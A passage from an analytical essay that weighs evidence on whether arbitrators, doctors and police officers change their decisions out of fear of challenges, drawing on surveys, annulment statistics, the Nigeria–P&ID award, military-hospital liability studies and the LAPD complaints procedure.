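The arbitrators' admissions from 2015 are the strongest evidence in the surveys. They bear directly on the third link, that overseers change their decisions because of the threat, and they come from the only people who know why they ruled as they did. An arbitrator also gains little by telling a researcher that fear has influenced her work.

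Even so, "many" arbitrators is imprecise, and the admission is fairly comfortable to make, since wanting to protect the award sounds better than being too busy to read the objections. The admissions also don't establish the fourth link, that oversight got worse, because an arbitrator who lets the risk of annulment influence her may be using good judgement.

Later complaints are weaker evidence than they look, because they aren't independent of the first survey. By 2018, people in arbitration had had three years to read about due process paranoia, and a lawyer who knew the phrase could easily apply it to any tribunal that granted an extension.

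### Paranoia or prudence?

In *Dispelling due process paranoia*, a lecture he gave as Chief Justice of Singapore, Menon (2020) said that the term "due process paranoia" is "far from neutral", because it assumes without explanation that the fear is misconceived. He then argued that the fear is misplaced because arbitrators misunderstand the law, which requires that each party have a reasonable opportunity to present its case, not an unlimited one. He cited a then-recent judgment of Singapore's Court of Appeal, under which a court should ask whether the tribunal's conduct was within the range of what a reasonable and fair-minded tribunal might have done.

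Menon also argues that an arbitrator does not have to trade fairness against efficiency. Delay and cost favour the party with more money, so an arbitrator who keeps granting extensions to be fair to one side may be unfair to the other.

Robin Oldenstam, an arbitration lawyer, raised the possibility that tribunals' caution is prudent in the title of his chapter in the *Stockholm Arbitration Yearbook 2019*, "Due Process Paranoia or Prudence?". At a conference in Norway, Oldenstam (2020, *Procedural Management in Arbitration*) advised tribunals to be polite but firm, set a clear timetable and resist changes that could delay the final award. He noted that under a 2019 decision of Sweden's Supreme Court, a challenge to a procedural ruling succeeds only if the ruling was "unjustifiable". But he also saw a growing tendency to challenge awards, and he recommended that tribunals try, within reason,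 to leave the losing party in particular satisfied with the procedure. An arbitrator who follows this advice will sometimes grant a request that she could safely have refused.

Suppose another extension would cost the other side $50,000, while an annulment would force both companies to repeat a $5 million arbitration. Ignoring other factors, the cautious choice of granting the extension is better for the parties as a whole if refusing would raise the risk of annulment by more than one percentage point.

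An arbitrator who correctly believes that a refusal would add two points is being prudent. If the true figure is a tenth of a point, her caution is either exaggerated or defensive. In each case, she could truthfully tell an interviewer that concern about a challenge had influenced her, so we can't tell from the 2015 admissions how much of the caution was paranoia.

The case for prudence is weaker if we look beyond a single request. Kluwer Arbitration Blog argued in 2025 that a fearful tribunal encourages difficult parties to file repeated and often baseless applications, in the hope that it will grant some of them. If one cautious extension leads to nine more requests and the arbitrator grants them all, the other side loses $500,000. An arbitrator who weighs each request separately could miss the cost of the further requests that giving in encourages.

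Giving in can also make it riskier for other arbitrators to be firm. Menon cites a warning by Constantine Partasides and Ben Prewett that repeated concessions create an "inefficient norm" that people will use to judge later complaints. Stith similarly argues that overcautious rulings on confessions can gradually become the legal standard. If most tribunals grant a third extension, a tribunal that refuses one starts to look unreasonable, even if every arbitrator who granted one had a sensible reason.

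Pressure from a party may not always make an arbitrator lenient, however. Menon also cites Lucy Reed, who thinks that relentless complaints about due process could wear an arbitrator down into favouring the party that keeps complaining, or frustrate the arbitrator into turning against it. But the examples that interviewees gave in 2015 were all of tribunals that yielded to the pressure.

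## Is the arbitrators' fear justified by what courts do?

In England, an arbitrator who refuses a third extension seems to run little risk that a court will annul her award over it. For a 2016 post on the Kluwer Arbitration Blog, Remy Gerbay searched for every reported English decision since the Arbitration Act of 1996 that cited the arbitrator's duty of fairness. He found more than 110, and in none of them had a court annulled an award because the arbitrator managed the case too firmly.

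Courts let some very firm rulings stand. One arbitrator refused to postpone a hearing, and another held a telephone hearing without a party that knew about it. A third dismissed a claim because the claimant had caused a five-year delay.

English courts do annul awards for unfairness, but usually because the arbitrators relied on a point nobody had put to the parties, so the loser had no chance to answer it. Sometimes the arbitrators had also dropped the agreed procedure without warning. An arbitrator who wants to protect her award should therefore worry less about refusing extensions than about surprising the parties.

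A follow-up post, Wolters Kluwer's *Due Process Paranoia (Part 2)*, looked at what English courts do when a winner tries to enforce a foreign award. In 26 judgments, the courts refused enforcement six times and postponed it seven times, never because the arbitrators had managed the case firmly. The argument that a party had been unable to present its case succeeded three times. In one of those cases, the arbitrator was the sister of both parties and seemed to have relied on information that one of them didn't have. In another, a man too ill to attend a hearing didn't know that the other side would accuse him of fraud there. English judges ask whether something outside the party's control stopped it from presenting its case, so a company that wastes the time it was given is unlikely to succeed.

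### Beyond England

England is known for supporting arbitration, so Gerbay's result might not hold elsewhere. *Annulment of arbitral awards by state court* (2018), a draft study by the International Bar Association's Arbitration Committee, tested this in 13 jurisdictions, including China, Brazil and the United States. It concluded that courts rarely annul an award for procedural reasons alone.

Lawyers in each country filled in a form that listed typical firm rulings, such as refusing to hear a witness or ignoring late evidence, and noted how courts had responded. They left many entries blank. The Belgian contributor, for example, listed no decision about an arbitrator who disregarded late evidence. That gives an arbitrator in Brussels little reassurance, because the question may never have come up in court.

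Brazil provides the clearest counterexamples. In April 2007, a court in Rio de Janeiro annulled an award after a respondent complained that it had had no opportunity to file a defence or produce evidence. Few people would call that firm case management, but that October a São Paulo court annulled an award because the tribunal had declined to hear listed witnesses. An arbitrator who read the São Paulo decision had a good reason to hear every listed witness, however pointless the testimony seemed.

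Brazilian courts later became more relaxed, so a fear that was prudent in 2007 could be exaggerated ten years later. The draft lists five decisions from 2013 to 2017 in which a party complained that it couldn't present witnesses or other oral evidence. The courts upheld all five awards, and several reasoned that tribunals have the power to decide what evidence they need.

### Success rates from 4% to 53%

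More recent figures for England seem to contradict each other.

The law firm Reed Smith's *International Arbitration Report 2025* (2025) examined 178 challenges in reported English cases from 2018 to 2024 and found that 38% succeeded. CMS's *England* (2026) used the annual statistics of the Commercial Court, which hears most such challenges, and found just under four successes a year. The court's own latest figures are in Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *The Commercial Court Report 2024–2025* (2026).

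| What was counted | Challenges | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CMS: all applications filed, 2018–24 | 555 | about 4% |
| Reed Smith: challenges in reported cases, 2018–24 | 178 | 38% |
| Courts and Tribunals Judiciary: serious-irregularity applications filed in 2023–24 | 39 | 21% |
| The same applications, but only those a judge had decided | 15 | 53% |

Much of the gap comes from unreported cases. A judge who dismisses a hopeless challenge in a few lines may never publish a decision, so successful challenges are overrepresented in reported cases. Baker Botts, another law firm, noticed the same gap over eight months of 2020–21, when challengers won in seven of 17 reported judgments, although official statistics put the usual success rate at around 5%.

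Success rates also vary with the ground of challenge. England unusually lets parties appeal on a point of law, and those appeals succeeded half of the time in Reed Smith's data, but they have nothing to do with a refused extension. A party aggrieved by a refusal would allege serious irregularity, and those challenges succeeded only 16% of the times they were argued. Among them, parties complained 49 times that the tribunal had breached its general duty, which includes fairness, and won 12 times. They complained 15 times that it had not followed the agreed procedure, and always lost. Reed Smith doesn't give the facts of the 12 successes, so a few could involve firm rulings. But it says the most common serious-irregularity complaint is that arbitrators decided on a ground nobody had raised, which fits what Gerbay found.

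The low figure from CMS, by contrast, seems to count unfinished cases as failures. CMS found only two successes among the 113 applications from 2023–24. By the court's next report, eight serious-irregularity applications and three challenges to a tribunal's jurisdiction from that year had partly succeeded. The court doesn't say what the eight were about or whether several came from the same dispute. Of the 48 serious-irregularity applications from 2024–25, judges had dismissed 13 and granted none, but 26 were still pending, so it is too early to calculate a success rate.

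The chance that a court will disturb a given award is lower than these percentages, because most losing parties never go to court. Reed Smith estimates that tribunals in England made between 700 and 1,000 awards in 2019, and it found challenges to 24 awards and decisions from that year, or about 3%. This is probably too low, since it leaves out unreported challenges. The Commercial Court received 84 applications in 2019–20, which would be 8% to 12% of a year's awards. Of those applications, 28 alleged serious irregularity, which would be 3% to 4% of awards. If a fifth of them succeeded, as in the latest count for 2023–24, courts would disturb less than 1% of awards on this ground.

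French courts annul awards at a similar rate to the one Reed Smith found for serious irregularity in England. CMS's *France* (2026) collected 87 decisions that the Paris Court of Appeal made between 2022 and September 2025, in which the court annulled 16 awards (18%) in whole or in part. The true rate is probably lower, because there is no official register and annulments are always published while dismissals may not be. The most relevant complaint here is that a party had no proper chance to present its case or answer the other side's. In Reed Smith's French data, which go back to 2011, parties made this argument in 69 cases before the courts of appeal and won on it in two.

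*Empirical Analysis of National Court Judgements in Commercial Arbitration* (Sasson, 2022) has the largest sample, with 504 attempts to annul awards in a database covering 74 jurisdictions. About 23% succeeded. Inability to present one's case was among the most common arguments but was relatively unsuccessful. Sasson warns that editors chose which judgments to include, so this rate has the same weakness as Reed Smith's.

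### Does a low success rate make the fear irrational?

Awards might survive because arbitrators are cautious. If arbitrators refused only the most hopeless requests for more time and granted all the doubtful ones, courts would uphold every refusal they saw, and Gerbay would still find no annulments. But nobody could tell from this what courts would do if arbitrators refused the doubtful requests too.

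Also, most of the 110 decisions Gerbay counted weren't about firm case management. He names ten in which a court upheld an award despite a complaint about firm case management. Even if courts annulled one in four such awards, they would uphold ten in a row about 6% of the time.

The judges' reasoning is better evidence than the number of cases. Both the requirement of substantial injustice and the duty to avoid delay favour a firm arbitrator. A court that accepts the dismissal of a whole claim for delay is unlikely to object when an arbitrator refuses an extension. Unlike a success rate, this reasoning also applies to refusals somewhat firmer than those that have reached the courts.

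Losing parties are selective too. Mondaq's *English Commercial Court releases updated s68 and s69 statistics* notes that the court attributed an earlier fall in challenges to potential applicants being deterred by how hard it is to succeed. If losing parties drop their weakest cases, the remaining ones should be stronger than average, and most of those still fail. But Reed Smith observes that some parties challenge an award just to delay paying, and their cases may be very weak. The first effect would raise the success rate and the second would lower it, and nobody knows which is larger. A better test would compare firm and lenient tribunals that faced similar requests, but none of these reviews does that.

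Even a failed challenge takes time, costs money and harms reputations. In Reed Smith's English cases, an average of 419 days passed between the award and the court's judgment, and a party that successfully defends its award usually recovers only 60% to 75% of its legal costs.

Whether this risk justifies granting an extension depends on what the extension costs. In the earlier example of a $50,000 extension in a $5 million arbitration, granting the request made sense only if refusing it would add more than one percentage point to the risk of annulment. The average English award's entire risk of being disturbed for serious irregularity is lower than that, though the risk is higher when a party is already threatening to sue.

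Even a failed challenge can cost the winner money. If defending the award would leave the winner $150,000 out of pocket, and refusing an extension makes a failed challenge ten percentage points more likely, the expected cost of refusing is $15,000. That is enough to justify an extension that costs $5,000, but not one that costs $50,000. So an arbitrator can reasonably grant the $5,000 extension even if she is sure her award would survive. If she grants the $50,000 one to keep her name out of a public judgment, her decision is defensive.

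The remaining argument for caution is that a single hostile court may block enforcement of the award if the loser's assets are in its jurisdiction. Gerbay accepts that this risk varies a lot between countries and that a tribunal rarely has time to research the law everywhere its award might be enforced.

The available data give this argument only limited support. Sasson reports no significant variation in success rates between jurisdictions and little evidence that parties do better in their home courts. CMS's *Lessons learned from around the world* (2026) found low success rates for challenges across the nine jurisdictions it covered, including Chile, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. But an average can hide a single bad court, and countries with few reported decisions barely affect it. An arbitrator has a real reason to be careful if they know where the assets are and have read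 a decision like the 2007 one from São Paulo, but not if they only have a general feeling that some court might object.

### Nigeria and the $11 billion award

In 2010, Nigeria signed a twenty-year contract with Process & Industrial Developments (P&ID), a company registered in the British Virgin Islands. Nigeria was to supply natural gas and P&ID was to build plants to process it, but neither did so. P&ID took Nigeria to arbitration, and in 2017 the tribunal, chaired by the former British judge Lord Hoffmann, ordered Nigeria to pay $6.6 billion. By 2023, interest had brought that to more than $11 billion.

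In *The Federal Republic of Nigeria v Process & Industrial Developments Ltd*, Knowles (2023) upheld Nigeria's challenge after an eight-week hearing in London. He found that P&ID had bribed a Nigerian official when the contract was being made, relied on false evidence that hid the bribery, and continued paying her to keep the bribery secret. During the arbitration, P&ID also obtained Nigeria's confidential legal documents, including one stating how much its lawyers recommended offering to settle.

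When Nigeria's lawyers asked for three more months to file evidence, the tribunal gave them two weeks. The court upheld Nigeria's challenge, but not because the tribunal had refused the longer extension, so the case doesn't support arbitrators' fear of being firm.

Knowles was troubled by how little the tribunal had stepped in as Nigeria's defence fell apart. Nigeria's lawyers plainly weren't getting instructions, and at the hearing on damages its leading counsel failed to put necessary points to the experts. Knowles said that the tribunal "took a very traditional approach" and asked whether it could and should have been more "direct and interventionist", but he left the question open. He also acknowledged that the tribunal had allowed time where it felt it could, and credited it with the greatest experience and expertise.

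This may not be a case of due process paranoia, because the judge did not suggest that the tribunal was afraid of a challenge. Fear could have produced the same restraint, since P&ID might have complained of bias if the arbitrators had started helping Nigeria, but so could the ordinary view that arbitrators should decide a case on what the parties put before them. More questions from the tribunal might not have uncovered the bribery either, because it came out largely through documents that courts later ordered people to disclose.

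The case does expose another weakness in the annulment statistics. Knowles wrote that the outcome could easily have been different, for instance if P&ID had not kept Nigeria's documents. If the fraud had stayed hidden, the award would have counted as one more that survived. A low annulment rate therefore can't prove that tribunals are deciding cases correctly.

The law firm BCLP took up the judge's question in *Arbitration and the Challenges of Corruption* (2024), a survey of 131 people involved in arbitration. Of the respondents, 60.8% thought arbitrators should be more interventionist in corruption cases when one party is poorly represented, compared with 54.6% of the arbitrators. BCLP suggests the lower figure may reflect concerns about due process, but only about 55 arbitrators took part, so the difference amounts to three or four people.

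Asked about particular steps, almost all the arbitrators (98%) thought it appropriate to put points to experts to test the experts' opinions, which Nigeria's counsel had failed to do, and 77% would point out arguments that neither side had raised. Both figures are higher than for respondents as a whole. But only 13% of arbitrators would help a weak party formulate its claims, compared with 22% of all respondents. They might be avoiding a challenge for bias, or they might think that the person judging a dispute shouldn't coach one side.

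## What does the evidence on defensive medicine show?

We can't tell from court records how an arbitrator would have ruled if nobody could challenge her award, but medicine comes closer to offering that comparison. For decades, American soldiers treated in military hospitals had no right to sue over negligence, while their spouses could sue over care in the same hospitals. If doctors treat the two groups differently, fear of a lawsuit may be the reason.

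### Two ways to stay out of court

In 2005, David Studdert and colleagues published a survey of Pennsylvania doctors that distinguished two forms of defensive medicine. As Newswise's *Defensive Medicine Widespread Among Physicians in Specialties at High Risk of Lawsuits* explains, "assurance behavior" is providing extra care of little or no medical value in the hope of preventing a bad outcome, discouraging the patient from suing or convincing a court that the doctor met the standard of care. "Avoidance behavior" is keeping away from legal risk, for example by giving up trauma surgery or turning away a patient who seems likely to sue.

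Giving in to a patient who insists on a pointless scan is like an overseer granting the third extension. Avoidance is closer to a wrongful refusal, which would be the opposite mistake.

The comparison with the arbitrator is imperfect, because a doctor may also order a pointless scan that the patient never asked for. That scan is defensive but not deferential, and surveys usually count it together with the scans patients request. A doctor can also pass the decision on by referring the patient to a specialist, much as an overseer might send an awkward case to her superior.

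### What doctors say they do

In May 2003, Studdert and colleagues surveyed doctors in six specialties that attract many lawsuits, including emergency medicine, neurosurgery and obstetrics. Of the 824 who completed the survey, 93% said they practised defensive medicine and 92% reported assurance behaviour. Among those who described their most recent defensive act, 43% had used imaging that the patient didn't need. In the previous three years, 42% had restricted their practice by dropping procedures prone to complications or avoiding certain patients.

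At least a third of the doctors must therefore have done both, giving some patients too much care and avoiding others. So fear of lawsuits didn't divide them into a lenient group and a strict group.

The response rate was 65%, so even if none of the doctors who didn't respond practised defensively, the overall share would still be 60%. A bigger worry is that Pennsylvania's malpractice insurance market was in turmoil at the time. Doctors who felt burdened by their premiums reported more defensive practice, perhaps because they were more afraid, or perhaps because they were keener to tell researchers how much harm the system was doing.

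Recent surveys in other countries also found high rates of defensive medicine. In *Defensive medicine practices as a result of malpractice claims*, an early 2023 survey of 1,797 doctors in Egypt, 84.9% said they ordered unnecessary tests and 89.6% said they avoided high-risk procedures. A meta-analysis by Zheng and colleagues, cited in *Medical Malpractice Stress Syndrome, Malpractice-Related Anxiety, and Defensive Medicine Practices*, estimated that about three-quarters of doctors worldwide practise some form of defensive medicine.

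These numbers depend heavily on what counts as practising defensively. *Defensive medicine practices and workplace violence among physicians in tertiary healthcare settings* reports that 95% of 340 doctors in Zagazig, Egypt, had practised defensively at least once in their careers, a measure that would include a doctor who ordered a single needless blood test years ago.

*Defensive medicine practices and attitudes toward malpractice among physicians in Jordan* surveyed 211 doctors about how often they practised defensive medicine, which is more informative than asking only whether they did. About 90% had ordered unnecessary diagnostic tests at least "rarely", 59% at least "sometimes", and 20% "usually" or "always". The doctors were much less willing to perform unnecessary invasive procedures, which only 9% did at least "sometimes".

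Researchers also disagree about which acts count as defensive medicine. *Physician spending and subsequent risk of malpractice claims* (Jena, Schoemaker and colleagues, 2015) cites a 1994 survey in which 98% of British general practitioners reported defensive practice. The listed practices included keeping more detailed notes, which probably helps patients. In a later survey of British hospital doctors, 78% said they practised defensively, but only 21% avoided high-risk procedures and 9% refused high-risk patients. The Egyptian doctors reported avoidance far more often, perhaps because doctors in different countries respond differently to the threat, or because the survey questions differed.

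Self-reports can also understate the problem, because doctors can't report motives they no longer notice. *Defensive Medicine in Israel* describes defensive habits as so ingrained that some have become "unconscious". In a Chicago survey that *Defensive medicine in dermatological practice* cites, 92% of fourth-year medical students reported assurance behaviour. Few can have had much experience of lawsuits, so they probably picked up the habit from their teachers.

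### Does the fear follow the risk?

Doctors' fear of being taken to court seems only loosely related to their chance of it. Katz (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, writes that doctors overestimate their own risk and that their perception of malpractice rarely matches how strict their state's law is. *High and low-risk specialties experience with the U.S. medical malpractice system* reports that, in a 2009 national survey, American doctors in lower-risk fields such as primary care were as worried as those in high-risk specialties.

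*Patients' rights in physicians' practice during Covid-19 pandemic* reports that emergency physicians in Romania were among the doctors whom patients least often accused of malpractice, but they feared accusations most. Doctors who had been accused before were no more afraid than those who hadn't.

In a survey in Egypt, by contrast, doctors who had faced a malpractice claim scored about five points higher on a 100-point scale of defensive practice, after adjustment for age and sex. Doctors who had suffered physical violence at work scored nearly six points higher. The survey can't establish what caused what, but it suggests that doctors may practise defensively because they fear angry families as well as courts.

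Doctors' fear of being sued has some basis, even when it doesn't match their risk. In the United States, 74% of obstetricians and gynaecologists face a malpractice claim by the age of 45, as do 55% of doctors in internal medicine, a lower-risk field, according to MIT News' *Moving beyond "defensive medicine"*. English arbitrators have much less reason to fear annulment, since courts seem to disturb fewer than 1% of awards for serious irregularity.

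The mismatch makes the effects of fear hard to study. If doctors in a state with few lawsuits are as frightened as doctors in a state with many, comparing the two states will suggest that fear has no effect, even if it changes how both groups practice. Many studies have nonetheless relied on differences in state law or insurance premiums, and Insurance Journal (2013) reports that they produced conflicting results. *Association Between US Physician Malpractice Claims Rates and Hospital Admission Rates* notes that even the direction of the estimated effect varies with how researchers measure the legal climate.

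Studying changes in the law doesn't solve this problem either. *Does patient behaviour drive physicians to practice defensive medicine?* points out that bad care may lead to more claims, higher premiums and new laws. When care and the law change together, researchers can't easily tell which caused which.

### Patients who couldn't sue

*Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) studies the US Military Health System, where only some patients could sue over negligent care. The system covers service members, their families and retirees. Under a legal doctrine that dates from 1950, active-duty members could not sue over care at a military hospital, though they could sue if a civilian hospital treated them. Family members and retirees could sue in either place.

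The simplest comparison would be between soldiers in military hospitals and soldiers in civilian ones, but these hospitals differ in many ways besides the right to sue. Frakes and Gruber therefore used the other patients to measure those differences. Here is how that works with invented costs per hospital stay:

| Patient | Military hospital | Civilian hospital | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Active-duty member | $9,000 (cannot sue) | $10,000 (can sue) | $1,000 |
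| Family member or retiree | $9,500 (can sue) | $10,000 (can sue) | $500 |

Family members and retirees can sue in both places, so their $500 gap must have another cause, such as how the hospitals pay their doctors. If that cause affects soldiers equally, it explains $500 of their gap too. The remaining $500, or 5%, is then the effect of immunity.

The data covered nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018). Frakes and Gruber looked only at hospital inpatients, partly because inpatient care carries more legal risk. They estimated that immunity from lawsuits reduced inpatient spending by about 5%.

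Patients aren't assigned to hospitals at random, though. If military hospitals sent their most complicated cases to civilian hospitals, the soldiers who stayed would receive less care for reasons unrelated to lawsuits. Frakes and Gruber dealt with this partly by studying the closure of military hospitals, most of which closed because of a wider programme of base closures. Soldiers who then went to civilian hospitals gained the right to sue without having chosen to move.

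Frakes and Gruber's online appendix lists 15 such hospitals. A closure made active-duty inpatients from the area 13 percentage points, or 23%, less likely to be in any military hospital. Around the same time, doctors began treating active-duty patients from those areas about 3% to 4% more intensively, relative to other patients. The result held when Frakes and Gruber left out each closure in turn, so it didn't depend on any one hospital.

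The timing supports their explanation, but the size of the change is puzzling. If only 13 in 100 soldiers moved, and their care accounts for the whole increase, those soldiers must have received about a quarter more treatment than before, which is far more than 5%. The closures may have changed something besides the right to sue, or moved the patients for whom that right mattered most. Frakes and Gruber's main estimates also use how far patients live from the nearest military hospital, so they don't depend on the closures alone.

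In another check, they looked only at conditions for which people can't easily postpone treatment, identified by how often patients came in at weekends. These patients presumably have less time to choose between hospitals. Immunity was still associated with treatment that was roughly 2% to 4% less intensive.

Neither check rules out other reasons why military doctors might treat soldiers differently from soldiers' families, such as pressure to get soldiers back on duty. When a soldier moves to a civilian hospital, that pressure ends at the same time as he gains the right to sue. But LaPointe reports in *Medical Liability Immunity Reduces Defensive Medicine, Costs by 5%* that the effect was stronger in states that don't cap damages for pain and suffering. We'd expect this if doctors were responding to the threat of lawsuits, and pressure to return soldiers to duty wouldn't obviously produce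 it.

The 5% could also be too low. Doctors in military hospitals treat both soldiers, who can't sue, and their families, who can. A doctor who gets used to ordering protective scans for family members may order them for soldiers out of habit. Liability would then affect the care of both groups, and comparing them would miss part of its effect.

Immunity had its largest effect on diagnostic testing, which was 22% lower for patients who couldn't sue. Similarly, doctors in a Massachusetts survey that Jena and colleagues cite said that 20% to 30% of their imaging was defensive. The two figures cover different patients and different tests, so the agreement may be coincidence. Still, it suggests that doctors can give sensible answers when researchers ask how much of their work is defensive, instead of whether any of it is.

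Frakes and Gruber found no measurable increase in deaths, unplanned readmissions or other harms among the patients who couldn't sue, which suggests that much of the extra care did little good. But even a study of this size could miss a small increase in deaths. About one admission in 210 in their data ended in death within 90 days, so a 5% increase would mean roughly one additional death per 4,000 admissions. NBER acknowledges that the results on quality are "not dispositive".

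The published abstract describes the evidence for the 5% reduction as "suggestive", which seems right. The comparison is much better evidence than a survey, but nobody assigned patients to hospitals at random. Soldiers are also healthier than most people, and their doctors are more likely to be salaried, so the figure might differ in an ordinary American hospital.

The law has changed since the study period. The National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2020 lets service members claim compensation from the Defense Department for malpractice in military hospitals, although they still can't take the claim to court. A follow-up study could use this change to check whether fear of claims leads doctors to order more tests. If it does, and doctors fear administrative claims as well as lawsuits, service members in military hospitals should have begun to receive more tests after the change.

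### When fear leads to less treatment

*Defensive Medicine and Obstetric Practices* (Frakes and Gruber, 2020) used the same rules to study childbirth and found the opposite result. Doctors performed more caesareans when mothers couldn't sue.

The data covered just over a million births in military families from 2003 to 2013, about 44% of them in military hospitals. Women who choose a military hospital may differ from women who choose a civilian one, so some of the analysis compared births to the same mother under different conditions. This removes differences between mothers that stay the same from one birth to the next. Frakes and Gruber also used the hospital closures again.

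Immunity raised the number of caesareans by about 4%, which would turn 25 caesareans per 100 births into 26. The researchers again found no measurable harm to patients and called the evidence suggestive.

A likely explanation is that scans and caesareans expose doctors to different kinds of blame. A doctor may be almost sure that a patient's headache is harmless, but if she skips the scan and he has a tumour, he can sue her for missing it. If she orders the scan, it is unlikely to injure him, so she has little to fear. An obstetrician can face a lawsuit whether she operates or waits, because the operation itself may injure the mother. As Gruber told MIT News, when doctors worry about errors of commission, meaning harm from something they did, defensive medicine can lead to less treatment.

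As with the river permits, the effect depends on which decision carries the greater personal risk. The same legal system can push a doctor towards more scans and fewer operations, so whether liability makes doctors do too much or too little can only be answered for a particular procedure.

Gruber also suggested that liability might improve decisions about childbirth. Doctors effectively earn more for a caesarean than for a vaginal birth, which encourages them to operate too often, and fear of a lawsuit may offset that incentive. The fourth link of the claim would then fail, because the threat would change what doctors do without making care worse, and might even improve it. But extra pay probably doesn't explain why doctors with immunity operated more, because they were military doctors, who are more likely to be on a salary.

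Other research on caesareans suggests the opposite. Jena and colleagues cite studies that found higher caesarean rates in areas with more malpractice pressure, and falling rates after states passed laws that reduced it. Comparing places and laws has its problems, but a 4% effect that Frakes and Gruber themselves call suggestive isn't enough to dismiss these studies. It is fairly clear that the effect of fear differs between procedures, but less clear whether it leads obstetricians to perform more caesareans or fewer.

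### Does extra care prevent lawsuits?

An arbitrator who grants every extension may be protecting herself against a challenge that would have failed anyway, but doctors may have better reason to think their caution protects them.

Jena and colleagues linked over 18 million hospital admissions in Florida between 2000 and 2009 to the malpractice records of 24,637 doctors. They adjusted each doctor's average hospital charges for patients' age, diagnoses and other characteristics. Then they checked whether doctors with higher charges in one year were less likely the next year to be involved in an incident that led to a claim. Comparing charges and incidents from the same year could have confused cause and effect, because a doctor who has just harmed a patient may start ordering more tests.

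Jena and colleagues found that higher spending went with fewer malpractice claims in all seven specialties they studied, and the difference was statistically significant in six. In internal medicine, the lowest-spending fifth of doctors averaged $19,725 per admission and had a 1.5% chance of an alleged malpractice incident the following year. The highest-spending fifth averaged $39,379 and had a 0.3% chance. The pattern also held when the researchers followed individual doctors over time, which suggests that differences in doctors' skill or communication with patients don't fully explain it.

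The Florida study also compared obstetricians by how many caesareans they performed, leaving out women with clear medical reasons to have one. Those who performed the fewest had a 5.7% chance of an incident that led to a claim, compared with 2.7% for those who performed the most. An obstetrician who knew these figures and cared only about avoiding claims would operate more. This is hard to reconcile with the military study, in which doctors operated less when patients could sue. Perhaps obstetricians misjudge which choice protects them, or perhaps the Florida doctors who operated more avoided claims for some other reason.

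The Florida data don't directly measure how ill patients were. This weakness probably doesn't explain the result, because if high-spending doctors had sicker patients, they should have faced more claims, not fewer. Jena and colleagues also couldn't tell whether the doctors who spent more feared lawsuits or simply liked to be thorough.

They also could not tell why higher spending went with fewer claims. More tests might catch more diseases, in which case the spending helps patients and may be partly worth the money. Or patients might be harmed just as often but be less likely to sue a doctor who seems to have tried everything. The military study partly supports the second explanation, since patients there did about as well with fewer tests.

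In either case, this protection is expensive. Doctors in the Florida data averaged about 119 admissions a year. At that rate, an internist who moved from the lowest fifth of spending to the highest would add about $2.3 million a year in hospital charges and reduce her yearly risk of a claim by 1.2 percentage points. That is nearly $200 million for each claim avoided, assuming that the spending prevents the claims. Hospitals usually collect much less than they charge, so the true cost would be lower, but still far more than any doctor would pay herself. She gets the protection without paying for it because patients and insurers pay for the tests.

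### How doctors differ from overseers

Doctors who practice defensive medicine are most like the arbitrator in that they protect themselves while others bear the burden. She protects her award by granting an extension that disadvantages the other side. In other respects, doctors are a poor model for overseers.

Doctors mostly treat people and only occasionally decide whether to let someone else do something. The patient who wants the care is usually also the person who suffers if the doctor gets it wrong, and he can sue if a treatment he asked for injures him. A doctor therefore can't count on the silence that protects an official who lets a factory pollute a river. So we can learn little from the medical evidence about overseers who become lenient because the victims of their leniency don't complain.

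Many doctors also earn more when they provide more care. A surgeon who recommends a doubtful operation may fear a lawsuit or want the fee, and fear is the more respectable reason to give. This is less of a problem for the military results because more of the doctors are on salaries. *The social justice dilemma of liability allocation in medical damage* also cites behavioural data suggesting that liability pressure leads doctors to provide more services under any payment system. But an overseer with no financial interest in saying yes may not respond as strongly as a doctor who profits from the tests she orders.

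Most importantly, defensive care usually consists of doing too much, while an overseer who defers does too little. A needless scan costs money but still gives the doctor some information, whereas an official who grants a permit because she fears an appeal learns nothing about the river. The nearest equivalent to the scan would be demanding a third water-quality report before deciding, which may waste months of the factory's time but doesn't give in to it.

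## Which other supervisors become lenient, and which become strict?

A police officer is more like the river official than a doctor is. He decides whether to step in, and the people harmed by a crime he lets pass may never find out that he could have stopped it. If overseers favor whoever can hurt them, officers should make fewer arrests once suspects' complaints carry more weight.

### Police officers who drove past

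Prendergast (2021), in *Drive and Wave*, tested this on the Los Angeles Police Department, which tightened its complaints procedure in 1998 and loosened it in late 2002. The department tightened the procedure after a scandal over an anti-gang squad, and courts overturned more than 100 convictions in the aftermath. Under the tighter procedure, every complaint triggered an internal investigation. Complaints rose from 2,712 in 1997 to 6,965 in 1998. The department dismissed 60 officers for misconduct in 1998, up from an average of 13 a year between 1992 and 1997.

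Officers couldn't be promoted or transferred while a complaint against them was open, even a baseless one, and investigations took almost nine months on average in 1999. Many officers believed gang members were coordinating false complaints to hold back the careers of effective police.

Crime victims could complain too, but they had much less power. Police make an arrest in only about a fifth of serious crimes, so a victim can rarely tell whether an officer was idle or unlucky. In the first quarter of 2005, the department upheld 71 complaints of neglect of duty, but only nine were for failing to investigate properly.

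Officers called their response "drive and wave". Arrests per reported crime fell by 40% between 1998 and 2002. By then the department had such a backlog of complaints that it let commanding officers dismiss the ones they considered frivolous. The arrest rate began to rise immediately and was back at its 1998 level by 2006.

Prendergast compared this with the Los Angeles Sheriff's Department, which polices other parts of the county and didn't change its procedure in the same way. Its arrest rate hardly changed, even at nine stations surrounded by areas that the city police patrolled, so a general change in crime is an unlikely explanation. The public also didn't know about the 2002 change, so the rebound probably doesn't reflect a change in how people treated the police. However, the city police got a new chief, William Bratton, in October 2002, and he may have caused some of the rebound.

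Officers' own accounts fit the claim. In a 2003 survey, over 90% agreed that the threat of complaints prevented police from being proactive on the street. The pattern of arrests also fits. Arrests for narcotics and prostitution, which usually have no victim to complain, fell by almost half, while the arrest rate for serious crimes fell by 29%. But officers usually hear about serious crimes over the radio, and it's harder to ignore a call from the station than a drug deal that nobody else saw.

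Prendergast points out that fewer arrests don't necessarily mean worse policing, because an officer who stops using excessive force may also make fewer arrests. After the department loosened the procedure, officers' use of force per crime rose by 35%, so the strict procedure may have protected some suspects from abuse. But homicides in the city police's territory rose by 49% between 1998 and 2002 and then fell by 30% over three years, while homicides in the sheriff's areas didn't rise before 2002 or fall afterwards. Prendergast is somewhat cautious about this comparison because homicide trends in the two areas already differed before 1998.

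### Tennis umpires who let play go on

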